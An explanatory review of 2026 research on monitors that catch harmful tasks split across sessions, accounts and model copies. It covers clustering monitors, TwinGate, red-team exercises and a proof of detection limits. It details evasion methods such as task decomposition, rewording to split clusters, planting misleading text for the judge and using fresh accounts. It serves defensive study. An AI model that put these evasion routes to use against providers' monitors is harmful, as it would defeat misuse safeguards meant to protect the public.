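The researchers justified a memory of 30 requests by assuming that the judge could read about 32,000 tokens. Leading models can now read a million or more, which is enough for the complete history of most accounts. A provider might therefore skip the memory and give the judge the whole history.

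*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared these options on attacks spread over many sessions with AI agents. One monitor judged each session separately, another read all the messages in order, and a third read only the 50 fragments that a ranking rule scored highest. All three used the same family of Claude models. The test used two sets of 54 scenarios, and in the second set a program had reworded the attacks so that no single session revealed them. The first two monitors each lost about half their recall on the reworded set, although the full history fitted easily into the model's context window. Only the monitor that read the selected fragments kept its recall.

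A short list of suspicious requests seems more useful to the judge than the full record, perhaps because the judge misses a few important messages among hundreds of ordinary ones. The experiment is small, and Azarafrooz warns against using its scores to predict error rates on real traffic. The prompts were first drafts, and newer models may do better. The test usefully reports false alarms separately for ordinary innocent users and for innocent users whose work looks like an attack.

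### Remembering what the customer has obtained

A suspicion buffer works only if at least some of the harmful requests look suspicious by themselves. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) avoids this requirement by recording what the model has supplied, whatever purpose the customer gave. Experts first list the components needed for each kind of harm. For phishing, which means stealing passwords with fake messages and websites, the components include a login form and code for sending email. After each session, a language model reads the replies and ticks off any components they contain. The ticks stay on the account permanently, and the monitor flags the account when it has received a set share of the components for any one harm.

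Isak and Dressman compared three monitors, all using the same language model as judge, on 336 test cases that covered phishing and an improvised weapon. The third monitor's precision is calculated from its recall and F1.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Keeps the 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Keeps a list of components supplied | about 95% | 75.0% |

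Memory clearly helps, but the difference between the two kinds is small. The test set is described as "balanced", which suggests that half of the cases were attacks. If so, the gap between 72% and 75% is about five attacks, and the list of components wrongly flagged about 3.6% of innocent users. That would be roughly 36,000 false alarms per million innocent accounts.

The list has a clearer advantage when an attacker repeats messages. In a separate test on 100 attacks, Isak and Dressman copied the messages of one session up to 25 times. The recall of the 20-message memory fluctuated between 59% and 71% for up to 15 copies, then dropped to 44% at 20, probably because the copies took up all 20 places. The list's recall stayed between 62% and 73%, since ticking the same component twice changes nothing. A simpler fix might be to remove near-duplicates before filling the memory.

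Ticks that never expire can get honest customers flagged, though. Suppose a harm has five components, the monitor flags an account that has three of them, and each harmless session has a 1% chance of supplying any given component. About 0.8% of innocent accounts would be flagged after ten sessions, and about 74% after 100. A freelance web developer could easily collect a login form, email code and hosting instructions in a week. Isak and Dressman found that harmless sessions mostly don't hide an attack, but whether years of harmless sessions start to look like one is a different question. Letting ticks expire would help, as would requiring the components to fit together, for example by targeting the same organization.

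The list also covers only the harms that experts have thought of in advance. Its main practical advantage may be privacy, because the provider can delete a conversation once the monitor has marked which components it contains. A suspicion buffer, by contrast, has to store the most sensitive things each customer has written.

### When one account isn't one person

All of these monitors that look across conversations assume that each account belongs to one person. But a business app may send requests from 10,000 people through a single account. The 30 most suspicious requests could then come from 30 unrelated people, and a judge could easily mistake them for parts of one plot. Safety identifiers like OpenAI's would let the provider keep a separate memory for each end user.

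Conversely, one person may have many accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that opening accounts takes money and effort and may itself look unusual, and they suggest that providers make it harder. But if the attacker in the worked example split the 20 harmful requests evenly over ten accounts, each account's memory would contain at most two of them.

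## Linking suspicious requests across accounts: the online stateful monitor of 2026

A provider can combine evidence across accounts without knowing which accounts belong together. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown and colleagues do this by combining evidence from requests with similar content, regardless of which accounts sent them. "Online" means that the monitor decides on each request while the customer waits for the reply.

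They started from a standard monitor that caught only about a fifth of the hacking attacks spread over separate contexts. A context is the text available to a model at one time, usually one conversation.

### The attack used in the test

In the test attack, one model has the whole goal and sends narrow, ordinary-sounding jobs to copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Each copy starts with an empty context, so the provider of the stronger model sees only the jobs. The tasks came from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles that are solved by finding a hidden string.

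The coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard puzzles alone and about 37% with help from GPT-5.2. It solved 40% when it didn't disguise its requests, so hiding the goal barely reduced the attacker's success. But the stronger GLM-5, used as coordinator, solved 90% both alone and with disguised help. This monitoring therefore matters most when the guarded model is much more capable than any model the attacker can run without safeguards.

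The standard monitor was a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, that scored each context for signs of hacking. It caught nearly all single-context attacks at a false positive rate of about 5% per session. Distributed attacks typically completed at least twice as many actions before being flagged. On average, the monitor caught single-context attacks while the attacker was still trying to gain access, but distributed attackers could carry out nearly the whole break-in first.

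### How the monitor works

The new monitor does the following for every request:

1. The standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score is very high, the provider refuses the request immediately.
2. A second model turns the same text into an embedding.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the *centroid* of each existing cluster, which is the average embedding of the requests in it. If the nearest centroid is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centroid shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.
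4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious entries from all accounts, without exact duplicates and sorted by score.
5. The monitor calls another language model, the judge, in two cases. The first is a request that scores high, but not high enough for an immediate refusal. The second is a cluster in which the *k* highest scores add up to more than a limit and at least *k* entries score above a minimum.
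6. The judge reads the most suspicious entries and a summary of the cluster, then decides whether to allow the current request.

The researchers set the limits using data that they kept separate from the final test.

Step 3 is a standard technique for grouping data that arrives continuously. The survey *Data Stream Clustering* (2020) describes a 2017 algorithm that likewise adds each new item to the nearest suitable cluster or starts a new one. Step 4 resembles the suspicion buffer from the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, except that the earlier buffer held requests from only one account.

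The judge is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as strong evidence of misuse and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. It must not refuse only because of a mention of vulnerabilities or hacking exercises. Entries in a cluster may contain text written to mislead the judge, so it must treat them as data and never follow commands in them.

### Middling scores that add up

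Suppose a provider refuses any request that scores at least 0.9 and sends the judge any other request that scores at least 0.7. It also calls the judge when a cluster's four highest scores add up to more than 2.0, provided at least four entries score 0.4 or more. Six accounts each send a request about the same server software, and all six requests land in one cluster.

| Request | Account | Suspicion score | Sum of the four highest scores |
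|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | B | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | C | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 4 | D | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 5 | E | 0.35 | 1.85 |
| 6 | F | 0.60 | 2.10 |

The sixth request triggers a review, although none of the six would have triggered one alone. The provider could instead send every request that scores 0.6 or more to the judge, but it would pay to review them all, and most have no suspicious neighbors.

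The minimum score stops a few high scores from triggering a review on their own. For example, scores of 0.68, 0.67, 0.66 and 0.05 add up to 2.06, but only three of them reach 0.4.

The sum is used only to decide when a review is worth running. It doesn't measure the probability of abuse, because the scores aren't log-likelihood ratios and requests that scored near zero never count against the cluster. The judge still has to work out whether the requests fit together. In this example, the model has already answered five of the six requests by the time a review is triggered.

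### Why it costs so little

To find requests related to a new one, a monitor that has summarized a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters needs only 5,000 comparisons, one for each centroid. Comparing the new request with every stored conversation would take a million comparisons. Comparing every pair of conversations to regroup them whenever a new one arrives would take about 500 billion.

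Brown and colleagues write the cost of a request as:

T = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*

The O(1) term is the computation for the standard monitor, which doesn't depend on the amount of earlier traffic. *M* is the number of clusters and *d* is the length of an embedding, so *dM* is the computation needed to compare the request with all the centroids. *M* log *M* is the computation needed to sort the results. *C* is the computation the judge uses, and *q* is 1 if the monitor calls the judge and 0 otherwise.

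If embeddings have 1,000 numbers, the 5,000 comparisons take about 5 million multiplications, far fewer than the 8 billion operations per token that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for a 4-billion-parameter classifier. Most of the computation is therefore in the first step, which runs a language model on every request. A provider with a probe that needs little compute could presumably use the probe's score instead.

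In measurements, the computation for comparisons and the memory needed both grew in proportion to the number of clusters. This could become a problem on a service that runs for years, because the published algorithm merges overlapping clusters but never deletes old ones. The 2017 algorithm in *Data Stream Clustering* removes clusters that have lost most of their weight. But deleting old clusters would let a patient attacker wait until the evidence disappeared, as an attacker can with the memory kept for one account.

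For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor alone. Most of the other 1% had to wait for the judge. An agent may send 100 requests during one task, and if slow requests occurred at random, about 63% of such tasks would include at least one. But a pause of a few seconds matters little in a long automated task.

Speed matters because investigators can't take back replies the model has already given. After detecting the espionage campaign that Brown and colleagues cite as their motivation, Anthropic took ten days to map it. The company says Fable 5's safeguards included both classifiers that run during an interaction and analysis of misuse patterns afterward. The online monitor does some of the search for patterns during the interaction.

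### What the memory gained

For the main test, the researchers hid 50 distributed attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats, and repeated this five times with new samples of that traffic. The test's policy forbade solving hacking puzzles but allowed ordinary programming and defensive security work.

In this table, recall is per campaign, with one refusal enough to count as a catch, and the false positive rate is per conversation.

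| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better at every setting the researchers compared. The difference is largest in the last two rows, where the monitor reached the same recall with fewer than half as many false positives.

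The unit of measurement might explain why the standard monitor caught 75% of campaigns here but only about 20% of distributed attacks in the first experiment. The researchers give an example of a test stream with 272 harmful conversations. If these came from the 50 attacks, each attack had an average of about 5.4 conversations. If the monitor had an independent 20% chance of catching each conversation, it would catch at least one in about 70% of the attacks.

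Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal also overstates how well both monitors work, because the attacker keeps any earlier answers and may try again.

The false positive rates are too high for automatic refusals on a large service. A rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations, and about 400 among the 27,200 in the 100-to-1 test. In that test, the stateful monitor caught about 33 of the 50 attacks and the standard monitor about 27. Memory therefore helped catch five or six more attacks without refusing more harmless conversations, but the stateful monitor would still refuse about 12 harmless conversations for each attack it caught.

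Attacks are probably much rarer in live traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and each attack still had 5.4 conversations, a million conversations would include about 18 attacks. Even if recall stayed at 65.8%, the monitor would catch 12 of them and refuse about 1,200 innocent conversations for each attack it caught.

The gap between these rates and the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's cascade flagged is smaller than it looks, because the 0.05% is per request. If each request independently has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation of 30 requests has about a 1.5% chance of at least one flag. This doesn't show that the two systems are equally accurate, because they detect different kinds of harm.

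When the judge flags a conversation, a provider could have a much stronger model review it instead of refusing the request. This would be practical because only a few percent of conversations reach that point. The tests used GPT-4.1 mini, already a small, old model when the paper came out, as both the standard monitor and the judge.

The test doesn't show how the monitor would treat honest security professionals, because the harmless traffic came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks. According to the judge's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

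### How much earlier it catches attacks

Brown and colleagues also counted the harmful steps that an attacker completed before the first flag. If the monitor never caught an attack, they counted its full length.

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the 99th percentile of this count was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the standard one. This reduction of about 32% is presumably the basis for the paper's claim that the monitor catches attacks 30% earlier.

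This figure is weaker evidence than the recall figures. Fifty attacks repeated five times make 250 runs, so the 99th percentile depends on the slowest two or three runs. At these settings the stateful monitor missed 15% of campaigns and the standard monitor missed about 32%, so each monitor's slowest runs were probably attacks it never caught. The difference may therefore reflect which long attacks each monitor missed more than how fast it caught the others.

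The two settings probably didn't have the same false positive rate either. The stateful monitor's was 4.30%. The standard monitor's recall was 68.3%, and the table shows its recall passing that level between false positive rates of 1.47% and 2.72%. If it performed the same in both tests, its setting was stricter than the stateful monitor's, and a looser setting would have caught some attacks sooner.

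### Why the advantage narrows as traffic grows

A standard monitor judges each conversation alone, so adding harmless traffic shouldn't change its recall or false positive rate. The added traffic does affect the stateful monitor, because harmless requests join the same clusters as the attacker's. To catch about 85% of campaigns, that monitor refused roughly 3% of harmless conversations in the 10-to-1 test and 4.3% in the 100-to-1 test. Brown and colleagues conclude that the stateful monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows.

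The rule from the worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1% of the innocent requests in a cluster score just above 0.5. Four of them are enough to pass the limit of 2.0. If they occur independently, the Poisson formula gives these results:

| Innocent requests in the cluster | Average number scoring above 0.5 | Chance of passing the limit with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% |
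| 300 | 3 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

Once a cluster passes the limit, its most suspicious entries stay on the list, so every later request in that cluster goes to the judge. The trigger no longer separates suspicious clusters from busy ones. The judge also reads only the top few entries, so as the cluster grows, the attacker's requests have to outrank more innocent ones to be read.

If the provider raises the limit, a small attack with five middling scores may never reach it. Smaller clusters would hold fewer innocent requests but would be more likely to split an attack's requests between clusters. The provider could also subtract a small amount for each request, as a CUSUM does, so that a cluster doesn't pass the limit just because it is busy. This would reduce false alarms but wouldn't restore recall, because the attacker's few requests would barely change the total in a busy cluster.

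More harmless text also makes attacks harder for the judge to detect. In Azarafrooz's test, the judge that read the full log missed six attacks that the same model caught when it read each session separately. Selecting fragments for the judge helps only if they include the attacker's requests, and the judge that read only selected fragments caught 25 of the 26 original attacks but 19 of the 26 reworded ones.

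### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see each request's suspicion score and the cluster it joined, and could clear the monitor's memory and start again. Real attackers would normally not see the scores or clusters.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses:

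- Superficial changes in wording could place related requests in neighboring clusters, so that no single cluster collected enough evidence and the review came late. The researchers changed the monitor to consult a set of related clusters for each request instead of only the nearest one.
- Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. The researchers now remove duplicates, sort the entries by suspicion and show the judge only the top few.

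The algorithm described above includes these repairs. But the attack in the main test didn't adapt to the monitor, so the test's recall figures don't show how well the repaired monitor would do against an attacker who studies it. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

The testers also planted false evidence in their requests to mislead the judge, and the monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). It caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. The paper gives no false positive rate for these results.

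The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed to, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak even under new user IDs. It clustered each variant with the earlier ones, so the judge could read several failed or partly successful attempts together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related text from other sessions accumulated. Additional text within one conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

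Developing a jailbreak usually takes many attempts, which form a pattern visible across accounts. A detector that scores each attempt separately can miss this pattern even if it rates every attempt as moderately suspicious.

The exercise probably exaggerates the benefit, though. Each tester averaged about 500 sessions and 190 user IDs, so their attacks filled the clusters much more densely than a real attacker's would on a service with millions of customers.

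### Similar content as a link between accounts

Clustering requests by their embeddings can link accounts that share no name, payment method or address. The pieces of one hacking task often concern the same target, files or tools, so their embeddings may be close even when each piece sounds harmless. An attacker can avoid being grouped this way by making the pieces look unrelated.

The monitor needs both similar content and at least moderate suspicion scores, so some kinds of abuse would be hard to find this way whatever the attacker did. In the fake job applicant scheme, for example, requests for cover letters would join a cluster with those of honest job seekers, and hardly any would look suspicious.

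The method can also count strangers' requests against an innocent customer. When a serious flaw in popular software becomes public, thousands of administrators ask how to test for it in the same week, and attackers ask similar questions. The method then clusters the honest requests with real attacks. The judge is instructed to allow defensive work, but also to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as strong evidence of misuse. An authorized tester who opens a new session for each step could look like several people working together, because the judge is given session identifiers but not the user's identity.

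A monitor can also link sessions by how someone works instead of what they ask about. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on several independent AI agents inside one company, where a shared gateway records all their traffic. Its system compares the order of tool use in each session and the small habits of spelling and punctuation in the session's text. The system also measures timing, but gives it a weight of zero because it didn't help on the data used to set the weights.

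The system distinguished pairs of sessions in the same campaign from other pairs with an AUC of 0.82, while scores designed for single sessions did little better than chance. The signal remained when attackers who knew which features the system used, but couldn't see its scores, tried to disguise it.

But comparing pairs makes the base rate problem much worse. If the scores of related and unrelated pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a recall of about 15% at a false positive rate of 1%. A set of 10,000 sessions contains about 50 million pairs, so that rate would produce about half a million false links. Park and colleagues intend the system to help connect sparse attacks in a second stage, after other detectors have judged each session. If those detectors passed on only 100 sessions, there would be 4,950 pairs and about 50 false links, which an investigator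 could check by hand.

Similar content doesn't prove that two accounts belong to one person or that anyone will combine the answers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted the clustering design for accounts the provider couldn't link. The adapted design blocked essentially nothing under tight limits on false refusals.

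## Detection when accounts cannot be linked: TwinGate and a proof of its limits

Clustering by content helps little when an attacker splits a task into ordinary, dissimilar pieces and sends them from unrelated accounts. Monitors that track one account at a time, such as the one by Isak and Dressman, don't cover this case. Two 2026 papers, both led by Bowen Sun of Johns Hopkins University, address it. The April paper describes a monitor that uses no account data, and the August paper proves a limit on what any monitor can do in this situation.

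### TwinGate: matching requests by purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that requests from all customers arrive in one stream and that the provider can use only the text of the requests. Requests that serve one harmful goal can be about quite different things, so an ordinary embedding places them far apart. For example, a request for a script that goes through folders could be part of a plan to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, but its embedding would lie among those of thousands of harmless requests for folder scripts.

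TwinGate therefore uses two *encoders*, models that turn a text into an embedding. The team trained one of them, the intent encoder, on harmful goals that language models had split into pieces. Training moves the pieces of one goal close together and pushes harmless requests away from them. For each harmful request *i*, it tries to make this number small:

L(i) = −average over *p* of ln[ exp(z(i)·z(p)/τ) / Σ exp(z(i)·z(j)/τ) ]

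Here *z* is a request's embedding, and the product of two embeddings measures their similarity, up to a maximum of 1. The average runs over the other pieces *p* of the same goal, and the sum runs over all other requests *j* in the training batch. The constant τ sets how much differences in similarity matter.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one other piece of the same goal and nine harmless requests that each have a similarity of 0.1 to request *i*. If the other piece has a similarity of 0.2 to request *i*, the fraction in brackets is 23% and L is 1.46. If training raises that similarity to 0.9, the fraction is 99.7% and L falls to 0.003.

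Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so training never pulls them towards each other. A version that also grouped the pieces of harmless tasks did much worse. The training data also includes each harmful goal in its original, complete form, which has something in common with each of its pieces even if the pieces have nothing in common with each other. The test streams leave out the complete goals, since an attacker wouldn't send them.

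The team left the other encoder unchanged, or "frozen", so its embeddings still reflect the plain meaning of a text. It is there to recognize near-repeats, because the intent encoder alone might mistake repeats of a popular harmless question for parts of one plan.

For each request, the monitor does the following:

1. Both encoders produce an embedding.
2. If the frozen encoder's embedding almost matches that of an earlier request, the new request gets the earlier verdict.
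3. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the request if the intent encoder's embedding is close to that of any earlier request.
4. If neither encoder finds a match, the monitor allows the request.
5. The monitor stores both embeddings and the verdict.

The first piece of an attack normally gets through, because the memory contains nothing related to it. Step 2 also means that if the monitor wrongly blocks a common question once, it will keep blocking everyone who asks it until it deletes the question from memory.

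### How well TwinGate worked

The team built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, which includes about 604,000 standalone harmless requests, 250,000 harmless tasks split into pieces, and 8,681 harmful goals split in the same way. The same three models split both kinds of task, so that writing style wouldn't reveal which were harmful. The team kept a split-up harmful goal only if the target model treated each piece as safe and an automated judge gave the recombined answer its top rating for harm. A tenth of the goals served as the test set.

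The table shows what happens if step 3 requires more than one earlier match. The false positive rate is below 0.2% per request in every row.

| Earlier matches required | Recall per harmful goal | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With one match required, an attacker gets between one and two answers on average before the first block. That average presumably covers only the attacks that TwinGate caught. As in the test of the clustering monitor, an attack counts as caught if even one piece of it is blocked.

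At a false-positive rate of 0.2% per request, an honest customer who sends 100 requests has about an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if the errors are independent. If one request in 10,000 belongs to an attack and each attack consists of five requests, a million requests would contain 20 attacks. TwinGate would catch about 15 of them and block up to 2,000 innocent requests, or about 130 for each attack caught.

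The alternatives did worse than TwinGate. A monitor that read a window of recent requests had fairly good recall but flagged more than 10% of innocent requests. Llama Guard, which judges each request on its own, had much lower recall than TwinGate at a similar false positive rate.

TwinGate is also fast, because its encoders have only about 400 million parameters. On four GPUs it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with about 200 for classifiers of around 7 billion parameters. It processed 99% of requests within 300 milliseconds, and a provider can hide most of that delay by running TwinGate while the main model processes the prompt.

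Memory is a tighter constraint. A graphics processor with 40 GB of memory holds about 6 million past requests, which is only an hour of traffic at 1,700 requests a second. TwinGate covers a longer period by merging similar entries and deleting those that have gone unmatched for longest. Accuracy held up when the memory had room for a quarter of the traffic, which would extend the hour to about four, but fell sharply at a tenth. To catch attacks spread over weeks, a provider would need far more hardware and would have to keep a trace of nearly every request.

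The team also tested attackers who adapt. An automated attack tool succeeded 99% of the time without a defense and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Paraphrasing every piece raised this to 16%, and giving the attacker a full copy of the intent encoder raised it to 18%. The rates were low partly because TwinGate stores the tool's failed attempts, which makes its later attempts easier to match. However, the designers ran these tests themselves, and several image defenses that looked this strong failed when other researchers attacked them.

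The harmless requests in the test also came from general collections of chats and instructions. Few of them are likely to have asked for the kind of help sought in one piece of an attack, so the 0.2% is a poor guide to how TwinGate treats innocent people who need that help.

### Innocent requests for the same help

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun and colleagues) builds its test around requests from such people. A *matched control* is an innocent request for exactly the help that an attacker needs. For example, a thief and the developer of a backup program might both need code that packs many files into one archive. A monitor that blocks the thief's request because of its content will also block the developer's.

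To build the test, the researchers wrote 500 artificial programming tasks with an unauthorized purpose and ran them only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop the method and screened the other 491. A task qualified if it met these conditions:

- Two commercial models refused the whole task when asked directly.
- The attacker's own model, which had no safety training left, couldn't do it alone.
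- The protected service answered each piece separately.
- The answers, put together, passed automated tests of the complete task.

This left 262 tasks. The researchers call each piece an *operation*, meaning one function that the finished program needs and an automated test can check. They then had language models write innocent requests for the same operations, varying the language, setting and style. A request became a matched control only if its answer passed the same test as the answer to the attacker's request.

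The main dataset contains the 91 tasks in which every operation had at least ten matched controls. These tasks have 365 operations (about four per task) and 11,393 matched controls (about 31 per operation). A separate bank of 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly real chats, is used to measure the effect on other users.

### Two explanations for the same traffic

Suppose a harmful task needs operations A, B and C, and three accounts with no visible connection each request a different one. One person may own all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers may each need one operation for an honest project. The requests, their order and the account records can be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what happens to the answers after they leave the provider.

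A monitor's decisions depend only on what it receives and any random choices it makes, so it must treat the two cases the same way. Allowing all three requests stops nothing in the first case, and blocking one refuses an innocent person in the second.

Sun and colleagues prove that further analysis of the same requests can't separate the two cases. The provider computes embeddings, classifier scores, the model's activations and its draft replies from those requests, so each adds zero to the log-likelihood ratio. The proof doesn't cover evidence from elsewhere, such as a payment record that ties two of the accounts together.

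### The price of blocking anyway

A provider can still reduce attacks by refusing some requests without knowing who sent them. Theorem 1 in the August paper gives the best possible result:

Lowest possible attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

*B* is the average number of matched controls the defender is willing to block during one attack campaign. *D* measures how many it would have to block to stop every task. Each task contributes the number of matched controls for whichever of its operations has the fewest, and *D* is the sum of these numbers over all tasks.

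An attacker needs every operation in a task, so the defender only has to block one, ideally the one that the fewest innocent people request. Since the defender can't tell the attacker's request from the others, blocking it with probability *r* means blocking each innocent request for that operation with probability *r* too. Stopping every task with probability *r* therefore blocks at least *r* × *D* innocent requests on average. If the defender's budget for blocked innocent requests is *B*, then *r* is at most *B*/*D*, and the attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − *B*/*D*.

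Here is a small example with two tasks:

| Task | Matched controls for each operation | Fewest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 5 and 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 and 15 | 10 |

*D* is 5 + 10 = 15. If the defender accepts an average of 3 wrongful blocks, attack success can't go below 1 − 3/15 = 80%. The defender reaches 80% by making one random choice per campaign. With probability 20%, it blocks every request for the two operations that cause the fewest wrongful blocks, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Stopping both tasks for certain would block 15 of the 90 matched controls, about 17%.

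The single random choice matters if the attacker would accept either task. If the defender instead chose separately for each task, with a 20% chance of stopping each, it would stop both only 4% of the time, so this attacker would succeed 96% of the time instead of 80%.

In the real dataset *D* is 1,998, so stopping every task means blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 matched controls, or 17.54%. If at most 1% of the controls can be blocked, *B* is about 114 and attack success stays at 94% or higher. The total number of innocent requests matters less than how evenly they are spread across operations. With exactly one matched control per operation, *D* would be 91 out of 365, so stopping every task would mean blocking 24.93% of the controls.

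The formula describes the task that gets the least protection. A defender that cared only about the average could use its whole blocking budget on the tasks that can be stopped by blocking the fewest matched controls. It would stop a quarter of all tasks by blocking 2.23% of the controls, and leave the other three quarters with no protection.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker follows a fixed plan, makes one attempt per operation, and is equally likely to have sent any of the matching requests. The last assumption is the most important, and account history can make it false.

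### Why returning customers help

Suppose innocent people who need a certain operation have used the service before under the same account, while the attacker opens a new account for every request. The provider could then choose one operation per task and block each account's first request for it. This check would stop the attacker every time but block each innocent account only once.

Sun and colleagues compared two extremes. In one, all the innocent requests for an operation come from a single stable account, so the rule wrongly blocks one request per task, or 91 of 11,393 (0.80%). In the other, each innocent request comes from an account that never appears again, so the rule blocks all of them and the rate of wrong blocks returns to 17.54%. The rule stops the attack completely in both settings, and the text of the requests is the same.

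Real customers would fall somewhere between the extremes. The researchers also simulated hundreds of random ways of dividing the innocent requests among accounts, with at most 1% of matched controls blocked. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the results were between 36% and 91%. A provider whose customers mostly have long-standing accounts is therefore in a much better position than one with a constant stream of new accounts. A service that people can use without an account is close to the worst case.

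This protection weakens when attackers can retry after a block. With enough attempts, almost every attack succeeds unless the provider also refuses many innocent requests.

### What realistic monitors achieved

The researchers then tested eight monitors that a provider could build. To qualify, a monitor had to block at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of other innocent requests. They chose the thresholds on separate data, so a monitor could still exceed these limits in the test. The attacker attempted each of 21 tasks once, and the success rates are averages over groups of similar tasks.

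| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Matched controls blocked | Other innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Within both limits* | | | |
| Judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's classifier for single requests | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a list of functions requested so far | 100% | 0% | 0% |
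| *Over the limit for matched controls* | | | |
| Classifier of words and characters | 94.61% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Judge with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Comparison with known operations | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |

The best qualifying monitor let 97.64% of attacks through, and most of the others blocked nothing. On 11 groups of tasks unlike those used to develop the monitors, every qualifying monitor let at least 99% through. When the researchers chose the best threshold for these tasks in hindsight, 96% of attacks still succeeded with 1% of matched controls blocked, and 60% succeeded with 10% blocked.

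Poor execution explains some of this. Four of the monitors used a small judge with 2 billion parameters that received only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched controls began with more than 400 characters of background text, so the judge never received their questions. A stronger judge that received whole requests would surely recognize more operations.

Better recognition alone would not be enough. The researchers also gave a monitor an exact record of which operation each request would supply. With one record for all traffic, it stopped every attack but blocked 22.34% of the matched controls. The theoretical minimum for the same requests is about 17%, but a live monitor does worse because it has to allow or block each request before later ones arrive. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no innocent requests but also stopped no attacks, since every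 piece came from a new account. A hypothetical monitor that also had a record of which accounts shared their answers stopped every attack without blocking any innocent requests.

### What happened to TwinGate

TwinGate blocked nothing at any setting that met both limits. Settings that met only the limit on matched controls blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary requests.

Part of the problem was that the released version reads only the first 64 tokens of a request. The programming requests in this test were typically 1,300 to 1,800 tokens long, so it read less than 5% of the text, and in the matched controls over half of that was a shared introduction. The researchers removed the introduction, raised the encoder's limit to 512 tokens, and replaced an inaccurate search method. The intent encoder could then distinguish requests for the relevant operations from ordinary traffic with an AUC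 of 0.78. But its AUC for distinguishing the attacker's original requests from matched controls was 0.50, the same as guessing.

The repaired version still blocked nothing within the limits. Almost every request in the dataset had a near-twin asking for the same function, so nearly all the similarity scores were above 0.999 and no threshold could separate them.

The August test doesn't invalidate the April results. It ran TwinGate on long programming requests without retraining it, and the harmful goals in TwinGate's training data came from public safety benchmarks. TwinGate may well catch 77% of attacks whose pieces are unusual, but the August test uses pieces that many innocent people also need, and a similarity score can't help much with those.

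### How far the result reaches

All 91 tasks are artificial programming tasks, and language models wrote the matched controls. The number of controls for an operation depends on how many of the models' attempts passed the tests, so the 17.54% is not an estimate of how often real customers need these functions. If an attack needs an operation that nobody else asks for, that task adds zero to *D*, and the defender can block the operation without refusing anyone else. Nobody has published how many real attacks include such an operation.

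Task selection also favors the attacker. Of the 491 tasks screened, 229 failed the tests even without a monitor, because at least one answer didn't work or the pieces didn't fit together. "100% success" therefore covers only tasks known to work when split up. The main dataset also assigns each operation to only one task. If 80% of operations were shared between tasks, one block could disrupt several of them, and the burden of stopping every task would fall from 17.54% to 13.41%.

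The random assignment of roles is the most debatable choice. For each operation, the researchers treated each matching request in turn as the attacker's. This makes the attacker's request indistinguishable from the others by design, so the test can't show whether real attackers ask for things in a recognizable way. An attacker can rewrite requests to sound ordinary, and the classifiers rated requests written by the attacker's own model as slightly less suspicious than the other controls. But the theorem applies to an attacker who makes no mistakes, and real attackers are often careless. A small difference in wording or timing would let a monitor beat the bound.

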